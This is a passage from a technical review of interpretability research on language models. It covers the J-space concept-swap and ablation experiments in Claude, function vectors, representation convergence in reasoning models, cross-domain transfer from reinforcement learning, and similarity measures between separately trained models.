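A further experiment tested whether the J-space has a special role or merely contains one of several equally useful copies of the concept. For each intermediate concept, Gurnee and colleagues collected prompts that imply it through different clues. They averaged the activity over these prompts, subtracted the average for all concepts, and split the resulting vector into two components. The component in the J-space, built from 25 lens vectors, usually explained only 10 to 15% of the vector's variation. The remainder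 held the rest. They then swapped concepts on 90 two-step questions using one component at a time:

| What the swap exchanges | Trials in which the answer follows the swap |
|---|---|
| Lens vectors of the two words | 60% |
| J-space component only | 61% |
| Remaining component only | 28% |
| Remaining component only, with the concept's J-space values held fixed | 6% |

For the last row, Gurnee and colleagues reset the original concept's J-space values at every layer to those from the unmodified run, and most of the effect disappeared. So when the remainder changes an answer, it seems to do so mainly because later layers use it to recompute the concept and write that concept back into the J-space.

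Both components may normally contribute to the answer, so the 6% does not prove that the remainder is unimportant. With the J-space values fixed, one component represents China and the other France, and the experiment shows only which one determines the answer when they conflict. Even so, the J-space component determines the answer far more often than its small share of the variation would suggest. Probes and measures of overall similarity could easily miss it because they mostly reflect the larger component.

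### Tasks that do not depend on the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues also looked for tasks that need the same information but are unaffected by the swap. They gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish, followed by different questions, and swapped "Spanish" for "French" at the question's tokens.

| Task | Without the swap | With the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
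| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language, after the insertion of a French sentence | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the answers to the first three kinds of question changed to match the swap in essentially every trial, but the swap hardly affected the other two tasks. The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often for all five tasks, so only the swap revealed the difference.

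However, the swap did not alter the Spanish passage, so the model could still take the language directly from those earlier tokens when continuing the text. The experiment shows that continuation does not depend on "Spanish" at the question tokens, but continuation may still depend on the same lens vector elsewhere.

The character-counting test avoids this problem because it applied the swap at every position. The model read a passage with lines of roughly equal length and continued it, breaking the lines in about the right place. It must have had some estimate of the line length, but no numbers appeared in the lens, and the swap had no effect on the line breaks. When Gurnee and colleagues asked for the count, or for the first letter of the count written as a word, numbers did appear, and the answers followed the swap. This pattern held across 11 passages. In the line-break case, the absence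 of numbers in the lens while the model broke lines correctly is stronger evidence than the swap result, because the J-space contained almost nothing to exchange.

Another comparison points to two separate representations of the same property. Gurnee and colleagues showed the model a piece of JavaScript code and told it to imagine the code was in Python. The word "python" rose in the lens ranking, but a probe for Python code that used only activity outside the J-space barely moved. Past-tense sentences, by contrast, moved the corresponding probe by about six standard deviations, while the word "past" stayed far down the ranking. The model can use a grammatical property to predict text without having its name in the J-space.

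Gurnee and colleagues call the tasks that need the J-space "flexible" and the others "automatic". They concede that they cannot tell in advance which tasks will need it, so the distinction partly restates the results.

### What ablation removes

Gurnee and colleagues also removed much of the J-space at once, rather than individual concepts. At each token position, across a band of layers, they identified the ten most active lens vectors and removed the activity along them. They spared words that the unmodified model was about to say, so that the ablation would not simply block the answer from being output. Light, medium and heavy versions of the ablation covered different ranges of layers. Heavy ablation reduced accuracy on the two-step questions from near the maximum to almost zero, but changed the model's next-token predictions on ordinary text far less.

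They then compared 14 tasks. The main results for Sonnet 4.5 are:

| Almost unaffected, even by heavy ablation | Reduced to well below the level of the intact Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions | Trivia questions with free answers |
| Finding an answer in a given text | Summaries |
| Picking the odd one out | Completing analogies |
| Judging sentiment | Translation |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | Two-step questions, decoding a cipher, writing sonnets |

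Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model can parse and classify text without the J-space but needs it to infer abstract information from the context and to generate text from it. The results in the table may also mean that ablation partly impairs the retrieval of specific words rather than reasoning. In every task on the left, the model chooses from a few options or copies a phrase, whereas on the right it has to produce the words itself. Both sides include tests of factual knowledge, and ablation lowers performance on trivia questions but hardly affects multiple-choice ones.

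Results on school mathematics problems are evidence that this is not the whole explanation. In one version of the test, the model wrote out a full solution to each problem, and in the other it gave only the answer. Ablation did much less damage when the model wrote out solutions, even though doing so requires more text. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the written steps take over storing intermediate results.

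### How the circuits read the vector

The country swaps show that several answers depend on the same lens vectors, but they don't show how the model gets from those vectors to each answer. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) collects responses to the study that Anthropic invited from outside researchers and published. In his response, Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, describes how models recall facts. When a model processes "Michael Jordan", it retrieves much of its stored information about him at the token "Jordan", including basketball and Chicago, before the text has indicated which fact is needed. Attention later fetches the relevant part.

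If countries work in the same way, the swap may change a single lookup, in which the model retrieves Beijing, Chinese and Asia together at the word "France" and the rest of the sentence only determines which one it outputs. Or separate circuits for capitals, languages and continents may each read the country vector once the question is clear. The model would give the same answers in both cases, but several circuits share one representation only in the second. To distinguish the two, researchers could restrict the swap to one position and one layer at a time, then remove individual components to see whether the model loses only its knowledge of capitals.

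The swap covers every position and many layers, which makes the individual steps harder to see, because a word's vector can have different functions at different depths. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model sentences that hinted at a concept, such as a trip with croissants and the Louvre, and asked it either to name the country or to name a different one. Removing the vector for "France" in the early part of the middle layers hardly affected the model's ability to name France when asked to, but made it name France about five times as often when it was supposed to avoid it. Removing the vector in later layers made the model less likely to say "France" under either instruction. The vector seems to help the model avoid the word in the earlier layers and say it in the later ones.

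Gurnee and colleagues also examined the weights to see whether the network is built to pass on J-space content. In the middle layers, the next MLP amplified lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions, but it did not amplify the output directions of individual neurons in this way. They also identified the 1% of attention heads in these layers that most faithfully copy lens vectors from one token position to another. When they switched these heads off, 67% of the top 25 words in the lens remained at the most affected layers, compared with 86% when they switched off the same number of random heads. The predicted next token changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads.

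This explains part of how a concept becomes available throughout the network. It does not identify the neurons that turn "France" into "Paris" or "Europe", whereas Hindupur and colleagues did identify the neurons that compare two numbers in Qwen2.5. Earlier, Hernandez and colleagues found that a single linear map often approximates how a transformer gets from a subject to a related fact, for example from Miles Davis to the trumpet. The map summarises this step but does not show which components carry it out.

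Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI systems, raise a related objection in the commentary. The lens selects vectors for their effect on the model's words, so we should expect these vectors to have large effects inside the model too, even if each works through a different mechanism. Arithmetic and creative writing, for instance, might use separate sets of accessible concepts with little influence on each other. The four researchers see the copying heads as a sign of a common mechanism but find the evidence inconclusive, because average scores across the J-space could hide heads that serve only parts of it.

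How concepts enter the J-space is also unknown. The lens shows that the character count appears there when answering a question requires it, but Gurnee and colleagues have not identified what causes this.

### Representations of the task itself

To process "the capital of France", a model needs one representation of the country and another of the operation, "capital of". The swaps above change the country. Earlier studies changed the operation and found that one vector could apply the same operation to many different words.

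Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, gave models lists of example pairs, such as words and their opposites. They located a small set of attention heads that carry information about the task, averaged each head's output over many such lists, and summed the averages to get a function vector. When they added this vector to the residual stream in a prompt without examples, the model often gave the opposite of a new word. This also worked in ordinary sentences instead of lists. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) reported a similar result in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*. They copied the activity at one layer from a prompt with examples into a prompt without them, and the model carried out the task.

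A function vector for antonyms works with many words, just as the vector for France in the country swap works with many questions. These results suggest that a model can combine a representation of a task with a representation of a concept, instead of storing a different representation for every pairing.

Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do Different Prompting Methods Yield a Common Task Representation in Language Models?*, extracted function vectors from written instructions as well as from examples. Both kinds of vector helped models perform the task, but they came from partly different attention heads. Davidson and colleagues conclude that instructions and examples trigger overlapping mechanisms rather than one common representation. An intervention that works when the prompt lists pairs of antonyms may therefore miss part of the mechanism the model uses when instructed to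 "Give the opposite".

A model can similarly store the content of one concept in separate formats. According to work by Bogdan and Lindsey that Gurnee and colleagues discuss, a model stores a character's name or traits in one format while the text is about that character and in another after the text has moved on. The model can use only the first format to answer explicit questions about the character. Because the model holds both copies within one text, a swap that edits only one of them would give a misleading picture of how widely the model uses the information.

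Function vectors and the J-space may also be connected. Researchers have read function vectors as words, and the few attention heads that carry these vectors are at about the same depths as the heads that copy J-space content. Nobody has yet shown that the two sets of heads are the same.

### Limits of the lens and replication

The lens has vectors only for single tokens. It can show "black" but not "blackmail" when the tokenizer splits the word, and many abstract ideas have no one-word name. Some failed swaps may therefore reflect a poor vector rather than a concept that the model keeps outside the J-space. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues built vectors for about 12,700 common words of any length, using passages that each word would naturally continue. When they swapped the new vector for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven, the model said the composer of *Swan Lake* was German instead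 of Russian. Swapping the original lens vectors for the first fragments of the two names did not produce this change. On a larger set of questions, the success rate of swaps fell sharply for longer names with the original vectors but not with the new ones. However, the new vectors sometimes show the final answer in layers where the model should still be working on an intermediate step.

Even when the lens lists the right words, it does not show how they relate. If it lists "spider", "legs" and "eight", a reader cannot tell from the list that the spider has the legs. At some positions the top words seem to make no sense, and Gurnee and colleagues do not know how common this is. The output from the first third of the layers is noisy, which may be because those layers contain nothing the model could put into words, or because the lens cannot read such content there. Anthropic already uses the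 lens in safety audits of its models despite these gaps.

The study's title refers to the global workspace theory in neuroscience, in which specialised brain systems share information through a common store of limited capacity. Two of the theory's developers, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, see close parallels but note that the J-space is not a separate part of the network. The same units that carry its contents also carry everything else. The J-space is more accurately described as a common format than as a place where concepts are stored. Its capacity depends on how one counts. About 25 lens vectors are typically active at once, but when the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six of those words were present in the J-space at a time.

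Nanda accepts the central claim that models have some kind of working memory for intermediate concepts. He reports that he replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, so the basic result is not confined to Claude. He gives a practical reason to expect shared representations, which is that using the same direction is efficient when many circuits write and read a concept such as basketball, much as programmers agree on a standard interface. A concept that only one circuit passes to one other circuit does not need a common direction, which would be consistent with some tasks bypassing the J-space.

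Nanda treats the lens as an approximation to this memory and warns that its errors matter more in interventions than in readouts. Removing an inexact vector leaves part of the concept in place, and strengthening the intervention to compensate also amplifies the error. Failed swaps are therefore weak evidence that two tasks use different representations. He is also less convinced by the finer details, such as the measurements of capacity and amplification in the MLPs, and suspects some may not hold in other models.

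## What reasoning training changes and what carries over

The country swaps in Claude show that several kinds of question can depend on one representation in a trained model. Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer, so researchers can also study whether representations change while a model works on a single problem. They can also train a model on one subject and test it on another. If practice on puzzles makes a model better at mathematics, something has carried over, although it need not be a shared representation.

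### How one model represents renamed actions

Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026), in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, studied QwQ-32B, Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, on the planning task BlocksWorld. The model has to rearrange four blocks using four actions: pick up, put down, stack and unstack. It may hold only one block at a time and may not move a block that has another on top.

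In the "mystery" version, unrelated words replace the names of all actions and facts. In one set of names, "pick up" becomes "attack", "put down" becomes "succumb", "stack" becomes "overcome" and "unstack" becomes "feast". The prompt still states the rules for each action, so the model can work out what "attack" does, but the word's ordinary meaning doesn't help.

QwQ-32B solved 96% of the ordinary puzzles and about a third of those with "attack", and its average solution grew from about 3,600 tokens on the ordinary puzzles to about 16,200 on those with "attack". Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model of the same size and family without the reasoning training, solved 38% of the ordinary puzzles and none of those with "attack".

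Kharlapenko and colleagues wrote 300 puzzles using each of 15 naming schemes. Their analysis excludes the scheme that used random strings of letters, because QwQ recognised the task as BlocksWorld, which suggests that some version of the mystery puzzles was in its training data. In the other 14, accuracy ranged from 5% to 48%. It was lowest when the new words came from another coherent activity, such as "plant", "harvest", "nurture" and "prune", possibly because words with strong links to one another are harder to reinterpret.

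To get a vector for each action, they searched the last 100 tokens before a given point in the solution for every mention of the action's name. They averaged the residual stream over these mentions and over many solutions. Call the result r(a, N) for action a in naming N. Two further steps separate the action's role from the word:

c(a, N) = r(a, N) − mean of r(a′, N) over all actions a′

m(a) = mean of c(a, N) over all namings N

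The first step removes what all the actions in a naming have in common, such as a gardening theme. The second averages out the individual words. For "pick up", this leaves whatever "attack", "illuminate" and "swim" share when they are used as names for picking up a block.

As QwQ worked on a puzzle, its vectors for the same action under different names became more similar. The similarity levelled off after about 7,000 tokens, typically when the model moved from examining single actions to combining them into plans. Vectors for different actions remained less similar. In ordinary BlocksWorld, the vectors for the real action names also started out almost unrelated to those from the mystery puzzles and moved towards them as the model worked. The model therefore seems to build a puzzle-specific representation of "pick up" even when the name already fits.

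### Injecting the refined vectors

To test whether these vectors help, Kharlapenko and colleagues took them from 40 solved puzzles at 7,000 tokens and added them much earlier, between tokens 1,500 and 2,500, in the solutions to 100 other puzzles. Wherever the name of an action or fact occurred, they mixed its refined vector v into the activity h at one layer:

h′ = ⅔h + ⅓v

They then rescaled h′ to the length of h. Accuracy rose from 33% to 43% in the naming that used "attack". Vectors averaged over all namings worked about as well as vectors from that naming alone, so the benefit did not depend on the particular word.

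The ten-point rise is the best case, from the most effective of four layers in one of the most responsive namings. Across the 14 namings, the statistically significant mean gains were only 1.4 to 1.8 percentage points. Their p-values were between 0.021 and 0.044 in one-tailed tests, and none would remain significant after a standard correction for the number of tests.

A control experiment makes the result harder to interpret. Kharlapenko and colleagues gave the word for each action the vector of a different action, so that the word for "pick up", for example, received the vector for "stack". This lowered accuracy in the middle layers, as one would expect if the vectors carry the actions' meanings. From layer 30 onwards, however, the wrong vectors helped about as much as the right ones, so any benefit there must come from something the vectors have in common. The researchers ran this control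 on fewer layers and namings and describe it as exploratory.

In another test, the researchers replaced the activity at the action names instead of adding to it. The model did better with the correct averaged vectors than with shuffled ones. But it also kept reasonable accuracy when every action received the same vector, so it can apparently use other information in the text to tell the actions apart. Subtracting the refined vectors lowered accuracy by about 2.9 points more than subtracting shuffled ones. The evidence that the representations converge across namings is therefore much clearer than the evidence that this convergence helps the model solve the puzzles.

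### The base model adapts too

A model does not seem to need reasoning training to form new representations. Kharlapenko and colleagues had QwQ's base model, the version before reasoning training, read the solutions QwQ had written. The base model's vectors converged across namings in much the same way, only slightly more slowly. Similar convergence appeared in three other reasoning or instruction-tuned models and in one more base model.

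The ability to adapt is therefore present before reasoning training. Training may contribute solutions long enough for the model to adapt. A base model that stops after a few hundred tokens stops before its representation of "attack" has settled. This is consistent with earlier work by Ward and colleagues, which found that reasoning fine-tuning repurposes directions that already exist in the base model.

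But the comparison covers only how the models read text. QwQ's text may already explain what "attack" does, which would make the base model's task easier. It is also unclear whether the base model can use the adapted vectors. Kharlapenko and colleagues tried to steer it on the same texts and saw no noticeable improvement, because it could not handle such long contexts without breaking down.

### From puzzles to mathematics

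Training experiments test directly what carries over. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo3-7B-Instruct-SFT on four kinds of grid puzzle. The model is fully open and had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. It first learned to imitate correct puzzle solutions written by a DeepSeek reasoning model, then went through reinforcement learning on the same kinds of puzzle. Neither stage included mathematics problems.

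They tested the model on OlymMATH-Hard, a set of 100 olympiad-level problems, and on the American competition AIME 2025. Their main measure is pass@32, the percentage of problems solved in at least one of 32 attempts. Pass@1 is the percentage of single attempts that succeed.

| Training | OlymMATH-Hard, pass@1 | OlymMATH-Hard, pass@32 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
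| None on puzzles | 1.5% | 16.0% | 9.4% | 34.0% |
| Imitation of puzzle solutions | 2.7% | 23.0% | 27.0% | 73.1% |
| Imitation, then standard reinforcement learning | 2.8% | 29.0% | 29.6% | 75.4% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with a novelty bonus | 3.2% | 36.0% | 28.5% | 76.7% |

The novelty bonus gives extra reward to correct solutions that contain steps the imitation-trained model would have been unlikely to write. With this bonus, pass@32 on the hard problems rose from 16.0% to 36.0% over the whole procedure. On AIME, almost all of the gain came from imitation alone.

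Maniparambil and colleagues conclude that the training makes new problems solvable, but pass@32 can exaggerate this effect. A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 28% chance of solving it at least once in 32 attempts. At 3% per attempt, the chance is 62%. The original model might therefore also have solved a seemingly newly solvable problem if given more attempts.

The model also carried a way of writing solutions from puzzles into mathematics. A classifier divided its solutions into steps such as computing, checking, proposing a hypothesis and backtracking. Before puzzle training, a solution to a hard mathematics problem had 2.8 steps on average. After imitation training it had 19.6, and the number of checks rose from 0.1 to 4.0.

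Standard reinforcement learning then lengthened the chains of computing and checking but reduced hypotheses by about 70% and backtracking by 80%. The novelty bonus restored much of both, and Maniparambil and colleagues suggest that this is why it helps. Their evidence is thin. On the 16 problems that only the model with the bonus solved, just 3 of its 24 correct solutions contained the step sequences they treat as a sign of recovery from a failed approach. The analysis also covers only the written text, so it can't show whether checking a puzzle and checking an equation involve the same internal activity.

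### Transfer depends on the direction

Mathematics seems to benefit from training in almost any domain, but the reverse is not true. In Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), *When Domains Interact*, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train separate copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics, science, logic and puzzles, with 5,000 problems for each. The logic problems were about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth, and the puzzles came from 36 different types. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from the first training step to the last:

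| Trained on | Mathematics test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Training on logic puzzles about liars and truth-tellers improved mathematics scores almost as much as training on mathematics did. But training on mathematics raised the logic score by only 9 points, while training on logic raised it by 77. If all four domains relied on one general reasoning skill, and each kind of training strengthened it, the gains should be more symmetrical.

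Training on a second domain can also undo some of what the model learned in the first. A model trained only on science scored 38.3% on the science test, and further training on mathematics reduced this to 25.4%. A model trained on mathematics first and then science reached 40.8% in science and kept its mathematics score. The loss could occur because both subjects use the same components. In the earlier study of fine-tuned models, tasks that shared more components interfered with each other more. Yang and colleagues did not examine the models' internal activity, so this explanation remains a guess.

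Success in the training domain is a poor guide to transfer. In *Reasoning Gym*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) introduced a library of over 100 programs that generate problems and check the answers. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on one category at a time. Training on algorithmic tasks raised its algebra score from 23.8% to 52.9% and its geometry score from 0.8% to 23.2%. Training on games raised its algebra score to 45.6%, probably not through skill at games, because the model's play barely improved. In a related test, it went from solving none of the problems in a new game to solving 3.3%.

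*Reasoning Core* (2026) found something similar in a much smaller model, with 360 million parameters, trained separately on each of 95 tasks. Tasks that the model partly learned had the strongest effect on other reasoning tests, and tasks it mastered did not transfer better. This may be because the model can master an easy task by learning a narrow set of answers. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) also reports that transfer varies sharply with the training domain, and tries to predict it from the weight updates from each domain.

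### Imitation and reinforcement on the same questions

The training method can matter as much as the subject. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics questions. One copy learned to reproduce correct solutions written by a larger model (supervised training), and the other was trained with reinforcement learning.

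They tested both models on mathematics, other reasoning tasks such as science and coding, and tasks that need little reasoning, such as conversation and following instructions. They also measured how far training had moved the models' internal activity. For each layer, they found the two directions along which the activity varied most and calculated the average position along them before and after training. They then combined the results from all the layers into one distance.

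| Measure | Base model | Supervised | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, average score | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning, average score | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Little reasoning, average score | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |
| Shift in activity, mathematics | – | 19.2 | 8.5 |
| Shift in activity, other reasoning | – | 6.7 | 3.5 |
| Shift in activity, little reasoning | – | 38.2 | 36.9 |

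(The paper prints 60.0 for reinforcement learning on other reasoning tasks, but the four scores it lists average 51.0.)

Huan and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning transfers better than supervised fine-tuning because it preserves the model's existing representations. The shifts in the models' internal activity fit this explanation on mathematics and other reasoning tasks, but not on tasks with little reasoning, where both methods shifted the activity by nearly the same distance even though one model lost more than half of its score and the other improved. A single distance per group of tasks also can't show which representations changed.

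The two methods differ more clearly in the models' output. When asked to write a resignation email, the supervised model chose words that the base model would have ranked differently at 158 positions, compared with 14 for the model trained by reinforcement learning. The supervised model's choices included many instances of "Wait" and "Alternatively". Supervised training seems to have carried the style of a worked mathematics solution into tasks where it gets in the way.

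To summarise transfer, Huan and colleagues define a transferability index:

TI = 100 × (average relative gain on the other tasks) / (average relative gain on mathematics)

On tasks that require little reasoning, the index was −41 after supervised training and +29 after reinforcement learning. Relative gains give heavy weight to tests where the base model scored poorly. Nearly nine tenths of the +29 comes from one conversation test, where the score rose from 10.0 to 28.2.

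The averages for other reasoning have a similar weakness, because most of the gain comes from one planning test. The base model scored 10.7 on it, and both trained models scored above 65. On the other three tests, the average rises from 36.6 to 37.5 after supervised training and to 46.2 after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning therefore keeps its advantage without the planning test, but supervised training shows almost no transfer.

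The advantage does not extend to every model either. Huan and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared more than 20 published models, but *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on identical mathematics data moved Qwen3 and Google's Gemma-3 in opposite directions on many tasks outside mathematics. The outcome evidently depends on the starting model.

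### Components that help with mathematics and code

If transfer relies on a shared internal operation, some components should matter in several domains. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for such components in *From Outcome to Representation*. Their method, integrated policy gradient, estimates how much each component contributes to a correct final answer, even when the answer comes hundreds of tokens later.

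The method has the model write several solutions to a problem and checks the answers. An answer is either right or wrong, so researchers can't calculate directly how a small change in activity would affect it. Instead, the method calculates how a change would affect the probability of each written token, and gives these effects a positive weight in solutions that did better than the others and a negative weight in those that did worse. It repeats the calculation while scaling the activity from a baseline h′, usually zero, up to its actual value h:

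score(i) = (hᵢ − h′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂J/∂hᵢ(α) dα

Here J is the expected reward, and hᵢ(α) is the activity of component i when the scaling is a fraction α complete. A component can be a single number in the residual stream or a sparse autoencoder feature. Li and colleagues average each component's score over many problems and select the components with the highest averages.

Most of their tests used Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, a small model specialised in mathematics. Removing the top features reduced its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 63.0% to 28.8%. Removing random features reduced it only to 59.8%. On a test of general instructions, removing the top features had no more effect than removing random ones.

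To test for transfer, the researchers used mathematics problems to locate components, then amplified those components while the model wrote computer programs. The model's accuracy rose from 11.6% to 21.3% (from 19 to 35 of 164 programming problems). Amplifying the most active components instead raised it only to 12.8%, so the choice of components mattered.

The evidence for commonsense questions is much weaker. Li and colleagues located those components using programming problems, not mathematics, and accuracy rose only from 21.1% to 22.7%. Each question has five options, so guessing would score about 20%, and both results are barely above that. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether components for mathematics matter in commonsense reasoning.

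They also compared the sets of components selected on four datasets, including school mathematics, competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. They measured the overlap of two sets A and B with the Dice coefficient:

Dice(A, B) = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

The overlap ranged from 0.50 to 0.69, compared with 0.08 to 0.14 for random sets. Random sets are an easy baseline to beat, because some numbers in the residual stream are large for almost any text and may score highly on every task. A stricter baseline would be the overlap with components selected on a task without reasoning.

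The transfer tests also amplify components instead of removing them, so they show that components important for mathematics can improve programming, but not that the model normally depends on them to write code. The next step would be to remove them during programming, as Li and colleagues did for mathematics.

Li and colleagues also took the positions they had selected in the Qwen model and amplified them in a related model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. That model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 5 to 9 of 30 problems, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 60.6% to 63.8%. This result and the base-model comparison for QwQ both suggest that reasoning training kept some of the existing mechanism. The AIME result calls for caution because amplifying random components in the original Qwen model had already raised its score from 3 to 5.

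A different intervention also carries over from mathematics to code. *Efficient Reasoning via Constrained Optimization in Latent Space* (2026) compares the model's internal activity during short, direct solutions and ordinary ones, then uses the difference to guide the model. A difference computed from school mathematics or science examples also made solutions to competition mathematics and programming problems shorter and more accurate. The study attributes this to a general property of efficient reasoning. A simpler possibility is that the intervention controls how much the model writes, in which case the shared representation would be of style rather than of a reasoning step.

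### Rival explanations of transfer

Part of the gain attributed to transfer comes from better answer formatting. Automatic tests usually require the answer in a fixed place, such as a box at the end, and mark it wrong if it isn't there. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model at first scored only 13% on MATH-500, largely because it did not follow the required template. Training on counterexamples to mathematical claims taught it to follow the template.

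The same problem probably affects the four-domain experiment. The science test has four options per question, so guessing would give 25%, but the models of Yang and colleagues started at 8 to 11%. After training on mathematics or logic, they reached 19.6% and 21.5%, still below 25%. These gains could come entirely from answering in the right form. The mathematics scores also depend on how they were measured. The model trained on mathematics scored 66.3% in one part of the study, and a model trained only on mathematics scored 82.8% in another.

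Format can't explain all the transfer. The model trained with the novelty bonus gained more than the one trained without it, although both had gone through the same imitation stage and had presumably learned the template there. Stojanovski and colleagues rewarded format separately during training and report only answer accuracy, though a badly formatted answer may also be marked wrong. A better control would train the base model on the template alone, with trivial questions, and measure transfer from that point.

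Overlap with pretraining data could explain why mathematics scores improve so easily. Yang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that Qwen3 was pretrained on a lot of mathematics and few logic puzzles, so almost any reasoning training brings out its mathematical skill. Stojanovski and colleagues found some supporting evidence. Training on their mathematics tasks raised the score on a standard mathematics test by 9.7 points in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct but by only 1.1 points in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which started from a similar level. But the two models differ in more than their data. OLMo3 would allow a better test, because its developers have published the pretraining text and researchers could check how much of it resembles the test problems.

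A closely related explanation is that training gives the model easier access to skills it already has. It usually draws on work by Yue and colleagues (2025), who questioned whether reinforcement learning produces reasoning abilities that the base model lacks. The AIME results of Maniparambil and colleagues partly fit this explanation. Before puzzle training, the model solved 34.0% of the problems at least once in 32 attempts. After imitation and standard reinforcement learning, a single attempt succeeded 29.6% of the time, almost matching the earlier rate for 32 attempts.

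The rise in pass@32 to 75.4% seems to show that training added new skill, but it is not decisive without a test that gives the original model many more attempts. The amplification experiments also support the view that training makes existing skill easier to use. Li and colleagues improved the model's programs without any training, so the model already had at least part of the necessary skill.

Even if training only makes existing abilities easier to use, those abilities may include an internal operation shared across domains. A model might have one mechanism for checking results against the stated conditions in both puzzles and equations, and training on puzzles might teach it to use that mechanism more often. Or the model might only learn to write "let me check" more often, and then use separate mechanisms to check puzzles and equations.

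Researchers could distinguish these cases by locating the components that detect errors in puzzles and removing them while the model solves mathematics problems. If the mechanism is shared, the model should lose much of the improvement in mathematics that it gained from puzzle training, mainly on problems where it had caught its own errors. If the mechanisms are separate, it should still catch its errors in mathematics but miss them in puzzles.

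## Comparisons between separately trained models

Li and colleagues could amplify the same positions in two models because both belonged to the Qwen family. Separately trained models start from different random weights, so the 700th number in one model's residual stream has no particular relation to the 700th number in another's. Researchers therefore compare how the models arrange the same inputs, for example by checking whether two sentences that lie close together in one model also lie close together in the other.

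### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola (2024) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that as neural networks grow and train on more data, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if the networks differ in design, training task and kind of data. This is the best-known claim about comparisons between separately trained models, and it is a version of strong universality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects, as images and text are both shadows of the same world under the hypothesis. Huh and colleagues supported it with an idealised analysis in which networks converge on statistics of which events occur together.

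Their main experiment used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. They gave the images to vision models such as DINOv2, which learned from images alone, and the captions to language models. The better a language model was at language tasks, the more closely its arrangement of the captions resembled the vision model's arrangement of the images.

One can accept the measurements without accepting the philosophical part of the claim. *Reality and Practice*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICML 2026, accepts them but points out that they compare only how models relate inputs to one another. Models could come to relate inputs in similar ways without approaching any ideal form, because people use words and pictures in similar ways.

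### Two ways to measure similarity

Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, compares the whole arrangement. X is a matrix of one model's activity, with one row for each input, and Y is the same for the other model. After subtracting the mean of every column, researchers compute

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result is 1 if the two arrangements are identical apart from a rotation, a reflection or a uniform change of scale, and 0 if they are unrelated. The models can have vectors of different lengths.

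Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap compares only which inputs are close together. If Nₓ(i) and Nᵧ(i) are the k nearest neighbours of input i in the two models, the score for n inputs is

overlap = (1/n) Σᵢ |Nₓ(i) ∩ Nᵧ(i)| / k

Suppose that a vision model and a language model each represent five items by a single number, and that k is 2:

| Item | Position in vision model | Position in language model | Nearest two, vision | Nearest two, language | Neighbours in common |
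|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 | 0 | Dog, horse | Dog, horse | 2 |
| Dog | 1 | 1 | Cat, horse | Cat, horse | 2 |
| Horse | 3 | 5 | Dog, cat | Bicycle, car | 0 |
| Bicycle | 7 | 6 | Car, horse | Horse, car | 2 |
| Car | 8 | 8 | Bicycle, horse | Bicycle, horse | 2 |

The vision model groups the horse with the animals, while the language model groups it with things people ride. With two neighbours per item, eight of the ten neighbours match, so the overlap is 0.8. With one neighbour per item, it would be 0.6. Randomly pairing the items would give an average overlap of k/(n − 1), where k is the number of neighbours per item and n is the number of items. That is 0.5 for two neighbours and 0.25 for one.

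CKA for the same five items is 0.91. If the car in the vision model moved from 8 to 10, every item would keep its neighbours, so the overlap would not change, but CKA would fall slightly because it depends on distances. Huh and colleagues saw only a weak trend with CKA and based their claim mainly on neighbour overlap with k = 10.

### Similarity that arises by chance

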